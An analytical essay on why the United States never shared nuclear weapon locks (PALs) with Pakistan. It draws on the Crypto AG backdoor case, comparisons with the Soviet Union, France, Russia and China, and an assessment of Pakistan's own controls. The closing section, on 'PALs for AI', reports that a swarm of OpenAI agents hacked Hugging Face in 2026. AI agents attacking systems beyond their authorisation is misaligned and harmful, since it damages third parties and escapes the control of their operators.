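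The weakness in Crypto AG's machines lay mostly in the mathematics. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, designed encryption methods whose output looked random to customers but that its own computers could break. Crypto Museum names only one Crypto AG device, a voice encryptor, that leaked its key in its transmissions. This flaw was in the common design, so a customer who opened every machine in a shipment would have found them all alike. By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, roughly twice the share it expected to read without the company.

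Some customers did find weaknesses. Italy and Egypt had complained about one model by 1976, and Argentina's navy discovered a flaw in a newer one in 1979. Each time, the company supplied an improvement, but the NSA could still read the messages with more effort. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines learned that American and British intelligence had broken their systems. The company's mathematician, who was working with the CIA, persuaded them that only an older type of voice scrambler had failed, and they kept buying. A customer who finds a flaw and gets a prompt repair may trust the supplier more than before.

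A government laboratory also failed to settle the question. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had weaknesses built into machines for export. A Swiss military signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad. The office got one from a neighbouring country only in 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove tampering nor definitively rule it out, although the circuit did not match the user documentation. The allegation about the company was true, and the office's experts had an insider's account of what to look for.

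GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could check the machines and influence the design. It thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and build their equipment in Switzerland. The committee concluded that buying encryption from foreign suppliers was not a responsible choice for the federal government. It reached this conclusion even though Switzerland was on far better terms with Washington than Pakistan was, and had shared in the intelligence from the rigged machines. Buying from a Swiss firm did not guarantee security either. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation and commentary, adds that another Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies, which the defence ministry discovered between 2002 and 2008.

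Pakistan is on a target list from the 1980s, reproduced by Crypto Museum, that includes only countries using Crypto AG equipment. *US, German spies plundered Pakistan, India secrets via Swiss encryption firm* (2020), an AFP dispatch in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, also names Pakistan and India as customers. Neither source shows how many Pakistani messages the Americans read. Pakistan is not among the seven countries that Crypto Museum lists as the most important targets, and it is unclear whether Pakistan was still using the machines in 2001.

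Pakistani officials could not have known for certain in 2001 that the CIA owned Crypto AG, but they could have read the allegations. The *Baltimore Sun* linked the company to the NSA in 1995, and *Der Spiegel* followed in 1996. The company dismissed the claims as invention. No public account shows that the SPD had Crypto AG in mind when it answered Powell, so the case is better evidence that Pakistan's fear was reasonable than that Crypto AG caused it.

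A rigged lock would have been harder to exploit than a rigged cipher machine. Cipher machines produce messages that travel by radio or cable, so the NSA could intercept them without a hidden transmitter or access to the customer's building. A lock in a bunker sends nothing out. The weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines also yielded intelligence every day for decades, while a kill switch would probably work once before the victim removed the remaining locks. And Crypto AG's customers thought they were dealing with a neutral Swiss firm, whereas Pakistan would have known who made its locks.

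The case also shows that other governments may learn of a hidden weakness besides the one that planted it. From 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service gathered technical details of the weakened machines to read foreign messages itself. Five European countries shared similar knowledge among themselves, and during the Falklands War the Dutch navy passed its methods to Britain after the NSA had refused to help. A kill switch that needed a secret number would be harder for outsiders to exploit than a weak cipher. Still, Pakistan would have had to consider that India might one day learn of it.

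### Why the lack of evidence could not reassure Pakistan

No public evidence shows that any American agency planned to put a backdoor in a PAL for Pakistan, and Sanger and Broad describe no such plan. Washington decided against sharing its locks, so it may never have designed one for Pakistan.

The United States also had good reasons not to hide anything in a lock. If Pakistan had found a hidden function, it would probably have ended the cooperation and might have scattered its weapons to keep them from the Americans, the opposite of what Washington wanted. A secret way of disabling the lock would also have added another possible fault to a nuclear weapon. These arguments make a backdoor unlikely, though American intelligence has accepted comparable risks. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992, and after his release he publicly accused the company of rigging its machines.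 The Germans, afraid of exposure, sold their share, but the CIA kept the operation going.

The lack of evidence for a backdoor gave Pakistan little reason to rule one out, because a secret plan would have left few public traces. Suppose a Pakistani planner thought there was a 10% chance that an American lock would contain a backdoor, and that any such plan had a 5% chance of leaking before the locks arrived. Hearing nothing would lower the planner's estimate only to about 9.5%. The Crypto AG case suggests that 5% is not absurdly low. Suspicions about the company surfaced repeatedly, but the documents proving who owned it took 50 years to come out.

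Even sincere assurances would not have helped much. The American scientists who wanted to share the locks may not have planned a kill switch, but they might not have known if another agency had. Most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned their company, and some repaired weaknesses that the NSA had planted. In Switzerland, only the successive heads of the foreign intelligence service and at most two other employees knew the secret, and for more than 25 years they did not tell the defence ministers they served.

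## Whether law, distrust or technical difficulty stopped the transfer

American lawyers ruled against sharing the locks, and Pakistani officers did not want American devices near their warheads. Either obstacle alone could have kept the locks out of Pakistan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers another explanation in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study based on archives and 20 interviews. He argues that one nuclear state can transfer a complex safeguard to another only if their engineers already work together. American and Pakistani weapons engineers had almost no history of working together.

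His explanation depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. A simple safeguard requires little of it. Once a laboratory learns that a combination lock can interrupt a weapon's arming circuit, it knows most of what matters, so concept sharing is enough. A modern PAL has to survive years of storage, rough handling and deliberate tampering, and must still open whenever the right code is entered. Engineers learn how to achieve that from tests, failures and each other. To pass it on, an adviser has to spend a great deal of time with the other side's engineers discussing their particular weapon. Both governments have to allow the meetings, and the engineers have to trust each other enough to be frank.

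In December 1995, an American official asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining Russia's warheads without nuclear tests. He answered, "People." Warheads change slightly over time, he explained, and specialists who have never designed or tested one will not recognise the changes or judge the risk correctly. The exchange appears in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), a collection of Russian and American recollections gathered between 2012 and 2015.

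Ding compares four cases. By his account, American help succeeded with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and Russia in 1994–2007, but failed with China in the 1990s and Pakistan in 1998–2003. American advice to France in the 1970s is a useful fifth case.

### The idea of a lock, for the Soviet Union

The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet weapons to have locks as well, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. It had no realistic way to give Moscow a device, so it spread the idea instead. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the new American locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Americans also raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists who discuss arms control informally.

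Ding treats this as a transfer that needed no working relationship, because the locks of the day were simple enough for a weapons laboratory to reinvent from a description. According to a Russian participant in Hecker's roundtable, the two countries' weapons laboratories had no direct contact at the time and aimed their work against each other.

The speech's effect is harder to judge. The Soviet Union did build coded locks, and Russia still controlled those locks when Soviet weapons were left in Ukraine. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of warheads and might have built the locks without prompting.

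Distrust also explains the Soviet case about as well as Ding's theory does. The Americans described the locks in a speech, which could not contain a hidden kill switch, and the Soviet scientists who heard about them did not have to reveal anything about their own warheads. They could use the idea without trusting the Americans.

### Yes-or-no answers for France

The United States had refused to help France's weapons programme in the 1960s, but the Nixon administration reversed that policy and gave France more than a general idea. It used negative guidance, telling French specialists only whether their own plans were on the right track. Even a "no" could save a laboratory years of work on a design that would fail.

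Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor, made the arrangement public in 1989 and wrote that it "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The White House confirmed that it had discreetly shared some nuclear-weapons information with France since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Ullman nevertheless thought the policy had strengthened NATO's deterrent and repaired some of the damage from France's 1966 departure from the alliance's unified military command.

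The French case counts against a strict reading of Ding's theory. French and American weapons designers had little contact before the political decision to help, and their working relationship grew out of the advice. But France was an ally and could accept the risk of describing its plans to the Americans.

### Russia builds its own monitor

American and Russian weapons scientists began working together before the Cold War ended. In 1988 each government let the other's specialists measure the force of a nuclear explosion at its test site. Evgeny Avrorin, from one of the Soviet warhead institutes, recalled a worry that the measuring cables would also pick up secret details of the device. At first his side could not explain the problem without giving away the secret. Then the specialists realised that they did not need the high-frequency part of the signal for the measurement and could filter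 it out. Avrorin considered the trust gained in these tests their most important result.

In 1992, Sandia began designing accident-resistant containers for Russian warhead parts. During a visit that December, Russian specialists asked for a private meeting and proposed talks on taking warheads apart safely. The American government was slow to reply. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, set aside $1 million of the laboratory's own weapons money, and by the end of September 1993 the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues. Formal negotiations started in February 1994 and took only three brief rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) that December.

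Its most successful project was probably TOBOS, whose Russian initials stand for technologies that keep dangerous systems safe. TOBOS grew out of the earlier AMIS, which monitors a warhead inside its storage container. The Moscow institute VNIIA, Sandia's Russian counterpart, tested AMIS in a simulated storage site that opened in December 1999. Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets describe the procedure in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*. A truck delivers a container, and staff inspect it, attach a monitoring device to the outside and lock it in a vault. The device reports regularly to an on-site alarm station and to a second post many kilometres away.

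Sandia was meanwhile developing a similar system called T-1. VNIIA tested a T-1 in Moscow and Sandia tested an AMIS in America, and both systems worked. The Russian military directorate responsible for warheads then agreed to trials of AMIS, known as the TOBOS project, at a defence ministry institute near St Petersburg. The trials included versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. After the project ended, the ministry introduced some of the technology at its own facilities.

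According to Ding, Russia would not accept American-branded equipment for this purpose, so its engineers built their own system with American advice. Russia did accept American equipment for less sensitive work, including railway cars and tools for emergency teams. Pakistan seems to have made a similar distinction when it accepted American detectors but refused anything that would touch a warhead.

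TOBOS, a system of sensors, software and communications, is Ding's main example of a complex safeguard that former enemies shared. The monitor is attached to a container, so the Americans could help with it without learning how the warhead inside worked. If the monitor fails, guards get a false alarm or miss a real one, whereas a faulty PAL can stop a weapon from working at all. Russia's willingness to share work on a monitor is therefore limited evidence that it would have shared work on a lock.

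Cooperation between the United States and Russia came closer to the warhead itself at least once, at a workshop in Russia in 2000. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained how a common solvent could dissolve explosives stuck to other warhead parts, and Russian colleagues announced that the United States "has given us a gift". The technique was easy to describe, so in Ding's terms it was concept sharing, though years of contact had made the conversation possible. The programme held no other workshops on the safety of dismantlement, perhaps because the subject was so sensitive.

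### How the exchanges with China ended

China asked the United States for help with PALs long before Pakistan had a declared arsenal. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who later wanted to give locks to every new nuclear state, brought the request back from a visit to the Chinese test site in the early 1980s. He recalled that the Department of Energy refused because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, retells the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026).

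The official reason does not fit the treaty very well, because the treaty's ban on assistance did not cover China. If Agnew remembered correctly, the officials either misread the treaty or chose the most convenient reason to refuse.

China was still interested in 1994, when Hecker visited its weapons laboratories and his hosts told him they would like to cooperate on the safety and security of the weapons themselves. Los Alamos had already concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosives go off by accident at a single point.

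The State Department approved an exchange between the laboratories but limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and China's links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Officials from six agencies supervised the contacts, and the Department of Energy brought in laboratories that did not work on weapons. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists it had got to know. He and his colleagues had hoped that work on less sensitive subjects would eventually build enough trust to discuss warheads. The exchange got as far as a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to guard and account for nuclear material.

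Then a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. After the findings reached the press in 1999, the Chinese government ended contact with the American weapons laboratories. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it more likely that China had used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said that contacts between the two countries' laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Hecker writes that Congress ignored this advice.

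The engineers wanted to start again a few years later. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he supported new cooperation. China asked for a letter stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, tried several times to get one approved. Other officials agreed that the exchanges had been legal but would not accept that they had benefited the United States. China would not drop its request for both statements, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme.

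Hecker had championed the exchange, so he has a motive for blaming Washington, but his account of the failed letter is detailed and does not flatter his own efforts. It also counts against any theory that treats the relationship between engineers as the most important factor. Scientists in both countries knew each other and wanted to work together, but a dispute over one sentence stopped them.

Later contacts with China avoided the problem by staying away from technology. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme of 2014–20 that focused on defining threats and planning responses, since China could by then build whatever equipment it needed. Unofficial talks continued in July 2026, although NTI (2026) describes official engagement on nuclear security as "derailed" by competition between the United States and China.

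China meanwhile had another partner, Russia. Chinese weapons scientists began working with Russian institutes in 1992 and were still cooperating with them in 2020, according to a Chinese letter from that year. In 1994 Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with PALs, though Hecker offers no proof.

### The cases side by side

| Recipient | Did the NPT forbid assistance? | Relations with Washington | Contact between weapons engineers | What the recipient got |
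|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | No, the treaty did not exist | Hostile | Almost none | The idea of a lock |
| France, 1970s | No | Allied | Grew with the advice | Comments on its own plans |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | No | Friendly at first, then cooler | Extensive | Advice on a monitor that it built itself |
| China, 1990s | No | Wary | Visits, then supervised workshops | Help with guarding nuclear material |
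| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Yes, on the American reading | Sanctions, then alliance | Very little | Training, site equipment and perhaps the idea of a lock |

Pakistan was the only one of the five that the treaty treated as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the law is a strong explanation for what happened there. It does not explain China's case well, because the ban did not cover China and the Clinton administration refused on other grounds.

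A determined president also had some room to interpret the law. Nixon's officials found a way to advise the French, and the White House was still defending it as legal 17 years later. The Bush administration paid for equipment to protect Pakistan's nuclear sites despite a legal finding that seemed to rule it out. But nobody has described a similar attempt to find a legal way to share PALs. American officials might have tried harder if they had wanted Pakistan to have the locks as much as Nixon wanted France to have a better deterrent.

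General friendliness between governments does not predict the results. The Soviet Union was Washington's main enemy in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, yet American officials went out of their way to tell it about locks. Pakistan was an ally after September 2001 and received billions of dollars in aid, but it did no better than the Soviet Union on locks.

A narrower kind of distrust is a much better explanation. A country may cooperate with a rival and still refuse to put the rival's equipment in its warheads or to describe those warheads in detail. The Soviet Union listened to a speech, France got comments on its own plans, and Russia built its own monitor. No American device went into a foreign warhead in any of these cases. Pakistan's wish to hear the general concept and build the lock itself was therefore quite normal. Pakistan differed from France and Russia in how little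 advice it could get on those terms.

### Weak ties as a cause or a symptom

Ding's argument holds only if working relationships between engineers affect transfers independently of trust between governments. If governments that distrust each other keep their engineers apart, then distrust causes both the weak ties and the failure to transfer.

Plenty of evidence supports the second view. American sanctions and 25 years of Pakistani secrecy had kept the two countries' weapons specialists apart before 2001. American suspicion of spying first narrowed the contacts with China and then helped to end them. Even the Russian programme began with political permission. Rady Ilkaev, one of its Russian founders, thought it moved quickly partly because the countries' top leaders had approved specific projects.

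Hundreds of American and Russian specialists had met by the time the Russian programme ended, but strong ties could not keep it going either. By 2003 funding and the range of permitted topics were shrinking, and Russian politicians were telling their institutes to sign no new contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005, the two sides then argued over legal liability and intellectual property, and the remaining work wound down by 2009. Participants on both sides also blamed themselves for letting the programme spread from safety into arms control and the monitoring of dismantled warheads, which made the security services more nervous.

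But the Russian case also provides the best evidence that ties matter in their own right. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons scientist, said the early workshops showed his country's security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. On the American side, Paul White of Los Alamos credited trust between the scientists with the speed of the 1994 negotiations. The laboratories had started that work with their own money while officials in Washington were still deciding. In this period, contact between engineers seems to have changed what officials were willing to allow. Another Russian participant, Olga Vorontsova, concluded that sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship".

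RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of PALs that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. That conclusion fits Russia in the 1990s much better than the Soviet Union in 1962, when there had been hardly any contact.

The same process did not happen in Pakistan after 2001, despite Sandia's training programme. In Russia the work had moved from containers to an agreement on warhead safety in little more than two years. After nine years of courses in Pakistan, the Americans had no more access to its warheads than before. This counts against Ding's argument if any regular contact between specialists should build trust, but less so if only contact between weapons designers does, since the courses dealt with guards, fences and accounting.

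Ryabev said that contacts developed further when both sides benefited, because if only one did, "there would be suspicion." Vorontsova recalled that early contacts had reassured her institute that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each had much to learn from the other and less to fear from being copied. China had carried out about 45, and Pakistan had tested only in 1998. American engineers had little to gain from Pakistani designs, so Pakistani officers could reasonably wonder what the Americans wanted in return for their help.

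The contacts that make a safeguard easier to share can also teach the recipient other things. Hecker believes that China's visitors to Los Alamos cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular secrets, because ways of working stay useful long after secrets go out of date. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker tells this story to show Chinese ability and to rebut the claim that China stole its way to success, but an American official worried about proliferation could take it as a reason to keep engineers apart. Washington's fear of teaching Pakistan too much was thus partly a fear of the relationship between engineers that, according to Ding, a successful transfer requires.

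### What four cases can establish

Four cases are too few to separate explanations that tend to occur together. The ideal test would compare two countries with the same legal position and relations with Washington, only one of which had engineers who knew their American counterparts. Russia and China in the mid-1990s come closest. Both were nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and the same three American laboratories were seeking ties with both. But American officials worried more about Chinese than Russian spying, so the two countries differed in politics as well as technical ties. Pakistan differed from Russia in nearly every respect that might matter.

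The result also depends on how Ding classifies the cases. If the Soviet Union would have built locks anyway, one of his two successes is weak evidence for the effect of American help. If a container monitor is much easier to share than a warhead lock, the other success is not a close comparison for Pakistan. Archives and interviews can still show who refused and why, which is often more useful than comparing countries. For Pakistan, they point first to the American legal decision and the SPD's refusal of intrusive technology. No American or Pakistani engineer is known to have tried to fit a PAL to a Pakistani warhead and found it too difficult.

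The cases are better evidence of what is possible. The Russian programme's success is enough to show that countries can cooperate on warhead security without first becoming friends. It also shows that a country can refuse foreign equipment and still get useful help, as long as its engineers can discuss their own version with people who have built one.

Pakistan would have needed that kind of help even if American lawyers had approved the transfer in 2001. Its officers would still have refused a finished lock, which left advice as the only option. To get useful advice, Pakistani engineers would have had to describe parts of their own design, as the French did, to Americans they barely knew. Russian and American scientists had spent years working on test measurements and storage containers before they talked about taking warheads apart. Pakistani and American engineers had done no such work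 together, so even with permission to talk, they would probably have struggled to get beyond generalities.

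## How well Pakistan's home-built controls work

Pakistan built its own coded controls, and almost everything outsiders know about them comes from the people who run them. General Kidwai has called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs since the early 2000s, and Lewis notes that the journalist David Sanger nicknamed them "PakPALs". Pakistan has probably lost very little by doing without American locks in peacetime, when the weapons are stored in pieces under guard. The loss could be larger in a war with India, when assembled weapons might leave their bunkers and someone might steal or capture one.

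### What Pakistan says it built

According to published descriptions that Lewis cites, Pakistan installs the coded devices when it manufactures the weapons and issues the codes shortly before use. In Khan's similar account, the SPD releases the codes once the National Command Authority authorises a strike, and the crew enters them into the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, current and former officials say that at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code.

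Khan used to work at the SPD, yet he writes only that it has "most likely" developed a code-based system with a "two or three-person rule". Either he never learned the details or he cannot publish them. According to an article in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, the security establishment claims to have home-made coded locks, but there is no authentic information about what kind they are.

More is public about the controls on people. The National Command Authority Act of 2010 legally backs the staff screening that Pakistan adapted from the American model. It lets the SPD investigate suspicious conduct, sets prison terms of up to 25 years for leaking secrets, and covers retired staff. Pakistan filed no criminal charges against Mahmood and Majeed, the retired scientists who met Osama bin Laden in 2001, and put them under house arrest instead.

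Lewis put the SPD's security division at about 10,000 troops in 2010. Adil Sultan, an SPD official whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, put the security and intelligence divisions together at more than 25,000. Because the second figure includes the intelligence division, the difference between the two figures is a poor measure of how much the force has grown.

### A lock without tamper resistance

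Lewis doubts that the Pakistani devices are PALs in the American sense. He suspects that officials use the term loosely for several safety features, including sensors that keep an armed weapon from exploding until they detect particular conditions, such as those of flight. He thinks Pakistan probably has coded switches that let a pilot arm a bomb from the cockpit, or a crew arm a missile from its launcher, but without the tamper resistance of a modern PAL.

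His evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. American designers also build PALs into weapons at manufacture, and American crews can enter some codes from the cockpit, so those details fit either kind of device. Khan's opinion is better support, because he has some reason to present the system well but still thinks Pakistan is unlikely to have technical controls comparable to those of the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Engineers would also find tamper resistance the hardest part of a PAL to reproduce from a general description.

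If militants seized an assembled warhead without knowing the code, a plain coded switch and a modern PAL would both stop them at first. With enough time and a trained weapons technician, they might open the warhead and bypass a plain switch, though they would still have to defeat any sensors. The same attempt on a weapon with full American protection would probably wreck it. Tamper resistance therefore matters most when thieves have inside help and can hide the weapon for days or weeks. It matters much less if soldiers recover the weapon within hours, or if the danger is a crew without the code that wants to fire without orders.

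Lewis points out that the same code typically covers a large group of weapons, so one leaked code can unlock many of them.

No lock protects the uranium in a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues assume that a simple Pakistani warhead contains 15 to 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which thieves would still have even if they ruined the weapon. Storing weapons in pieces does not solve this problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that an unassembled weapon's core may be easier to carry off, and that spreading the parts over more sites gives thieves more places to try. An American PAL would not have reduced either risk, so in peacetime guards and staff checks matter far more than the type of lock.

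### Official confidence and its critics

American officials have usually vouched for Pakistan's nuclear security in public. In 2015 the White House press secretary, Josh Earnest, praised Pakistan's "professional and dedicated security force". A former administration official wrote in 2014 that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain weapons or material from Pakistani facilities. Even an Indian national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, called the arsenal safe. Other Indian officials were less sure after insurgents attacked a military base in Karachi in May 2011.

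American officials qualified their assurances. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2008 that the weapons were secure as far as he could tell, but added, "there are limits to what I know." Gary Samore, a White House adviser on arms control, believed in 2011 that Pakistan had good programmes in place, but worried that even the best measures might break down in a country under so much strain.

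Pervez Hoodbhoy, a physicist in Islamabad, made a more basic objection in early 2008, in reply to an article by Kenneth Luongo, an American specialist, and Naeem Salik, a retired Pakistani brigadier. The exchange appears in the Arms Control Association's *"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan*. Hoodbhoy accepted that electronic locks and staff checks make theft harder, but argued that they are "only as good as the men who operate them". For more than 25 years, he wrote, the army had nurtured Islamist militants as proxy fighters, which had produced extremism in parts of the military and the intelligence services.

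He also compared official boasts with events. In January 2008 Musharraf challenged anyone to take a single bullet from an army unit. Two weeks later Dawn reported that the Taliban had captured four military trucks, some reportedly carrying ammunition. In August 2007, about 250 paramilitary soldiers had surrendered to the Taliban without firing a shot.

Luongo and Salik replied that such events had little to do with nuclear security. They argued that American presidents had been attacked, and one killed, without the United States losing control of its weapons, and that Pakistan had likewise kept control during its recent political crisis. They were right that the capture of a supply convoy is weak evidence about the SPD's guards, who go through special checks. But the SPD draws its officers from the same armed forces, and Pakistani vetting has failed elsewhere. In January 2011, one of his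 own police guards killed Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab.

The two men also noted that Pakistan had suffered no known "systemic failure" of nuclear security. Hoodbhoy asked how anyone would know, since Pakistan had no oversight body. Other countries have had failures. Mian quotes Butler, an American general who had seen bombers crash in exercises and missiles explode in their silos because of human error.

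A clean record is also weak evidence when the event is rare. If Pakistan had a hypothetical 2% chance of losing a weapon each year, it would have about a 60% chance of going 25 years without a loss. A 2% annual risk would be alarming, but the record since 2001 could not rule it out.

Outside oversight has not grown since Hoodbhoy wrote. The SPD used to work under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a post that Pakistan abolished in its 27th constitutional amendment. The amendment created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, a post always held by an army general. The prime minister appoints the commander on the recommendation of the army chief and the chief of defence forces, and Field Marshal Asim Munir holds both posts. No court can review the appointment, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). General Aamer Raza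 became the first commander in July 2026. Astro Awani's *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026) describes the new command as the body that oversees the nuclear weapons.

Michael Krepon thought that the army's unity of command was essential to nuclear security and that feuding between the president, the prime minister and the army chief could endanger it. Having one man at the top of the armed forces may help by making such a feud less likely to split the army, but it also leaves fewer people outside the chain of command who could notice a failure and report it.

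### Short-range weapons and the codes in a crisis

Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Pakistan had about 170 warheads, the same as two years earlier, and that the number could reach about 200 by the late 2020s. Its plutonium and enriched uranium could in theory make 308 to 569 warheads. The team thinks the real number is much lower, partly because Pakistan has too few launchers for that many and probably keeps some material in reserve.

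The Stockholm research institute SIPRI also estimates 170 warheads for January 2026. Its estimate is hardly independent, because two of the same researchers wrote its chapter on the subject, Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*. SIPRI (2026) lists all 170 as in storage and none with deployed forces. India has an estimated 12 deployed. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China and India may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, but it does not list Pakistan as doing so.

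Short-range missiles make this peacetime picture less reassuring. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, which has a range of 60 to 70 kilometres. Kidwai said it was a response to Indian ideas of a quick conventional attack, in which eight or nine brigades would cross the border within two to four days. A missile with so short a range is useful only close to the fighting. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed. Kristensen and colleagues think such weapons are the main reason the American assessment of Pakistan's nuclear security moved from confidence to concern.

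Khan describes three choices for Pakistan in a crisis. It could keep the weapons in storage, which is safest against accidents and theft but weakens deterrence. It could send out warheads and missiles separately and assemble them only on orders, which he considers highly unlikely because a surprise attack might come first. Or it could send out complete weapons and give field commanders "partial pre-delegation", meaning standing instructions for what to do if they lose contact with headquarters. He expects the system to tilt towards pre-delegation. Kidwai, however, said in 2015 that the National Command Authority would keep firm control of every weapon in peace, crisis and war.

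If Khan is right, commanders would need the codes, or some other way to arm the weapons, before they lost contact. Lewis thinks that the authorities might hand out the codes, or that whole units might know them. An American PAL would then have restrained those units no better than a Pakistani switch would.

An American lock would still have been better if an outsider without the code captured the weapon, as might happen if Indian troops overran a Nasr launcher near the border or militants ambushed a convoy. This is the clearest case in which Pakistan may be less safe without American locks. The case is narrow because the captors would need the skill and time to bypass a plain switch. It also assumes that Pakistan would have deployed the same weapons either way, but some American specialists feared that better locks would encourage it to deploy more.

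### The fighting of May 2025

The closest recent test of these controls came in 2025. India attacked nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. Strikes and counterstrikes intensified over the next three nights, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani airfields before a ceasefire took effect that afternoon. India struck air and missile bases "that are likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to SIPRI's yearbook, as quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Analysts expect such attacks to push Pakistan into scattering its weapons.

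Pakistan does not seem to have made an open nuclear threat. The retired Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) finds in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that neither side did. A slightly more cautious American study, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, finds less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.

The exception was a meeting of the National Command Authority that, according to Kristensen and colleagues, the prime minister reportedly convened on 10 May. Pakistan's defence minister first played down the report and then said that the meeting had never happened. By Sood's account, news that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting had helped to change minds in Washington, where Vice President JD Vance had said on 8 May that the war was "none of our business". A leaked plan for a meeting can thus serve as a signal even if the meeting never takes place.

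None of these accounts reports that Pakistan assembled warheads or moved them towards launchers. That is mildly reassuring, but Pakistan would have tried to hide any such move. SIPRI's figures describe January 2025 and January 2026, so they would not show a brief alert in May.

Claims made during a crisis are also unreliable. In the 2019 confrontation, the Indian side told American officials that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's army chief told them that India had deployed its weapons first. Sood notes that such claims guaranteed Washington's attention whether or not they were true.

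### How much credit concept sharing deserves

Outsiders can photograph garrisons from space and read Pakistan's laws, but they cannot see whether every warhead has a coded device, whether the device resists tampering, or who would hold the codes in a war. If Pakistan installs the devices only at manufacture, warheads it built before it had them would lack them unless it has since rebuilt those warheads. Kidwai explained the system to audiences in California in 2006 and 2015, but Khan wrote in 2019 that the SPD seemed to have stopped discussing such matters in public.

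Even if the locks work as Kidwai says, American ideas may not deserve the credit, and former Pakistani officers say they don't. Kidwai began to speak of a "functional equivalent" at about the time of the reported American help, so the dates don't show whether the officers or Windrem's sources are right. If Lewis is right that the devices lack tamper resistance, they are roughly what a general conversation could achieve.

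Staff screening is a much better example of successfully sharing a concept, because Pakistan could adapt the American model without describing a warhead or accepting a foreign device. Pakistani officials admitted at a 2007 workshop that they still had more to do to control nuclear expertise, and Mullen said two years later that the screening had to keep improving. Pakistan has not published how many people the checks have turned away, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work either.

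## Proposals to share AI safety tools with rival states

### The lock as a model for AI

American writers on artificial intelligence began using the nuclear lock as a model long after Washington decided against giving one to Pakistan. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. In its final report in 2021, the commission recommended that the United States share techniques for preventing the unauthorised use of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders.

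The comparison suits such weapons well. A drone's weapon has to be armed before use, much as a warhead does, and a designer can make that step require a code. A mutinous unit without the code could not use the drone to attack. Other governments would benefit too, because one unauthorised strike could start a war that neither side wanted.

General-purpose AI models fit the comparison less well. A model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy and run on another computer, so a lock would have to sit in the chips or survive inside the file. An AI system can also do harm while its rightful owner is running it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so a lock that only checked who was starting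 them would not have prevented the hack.

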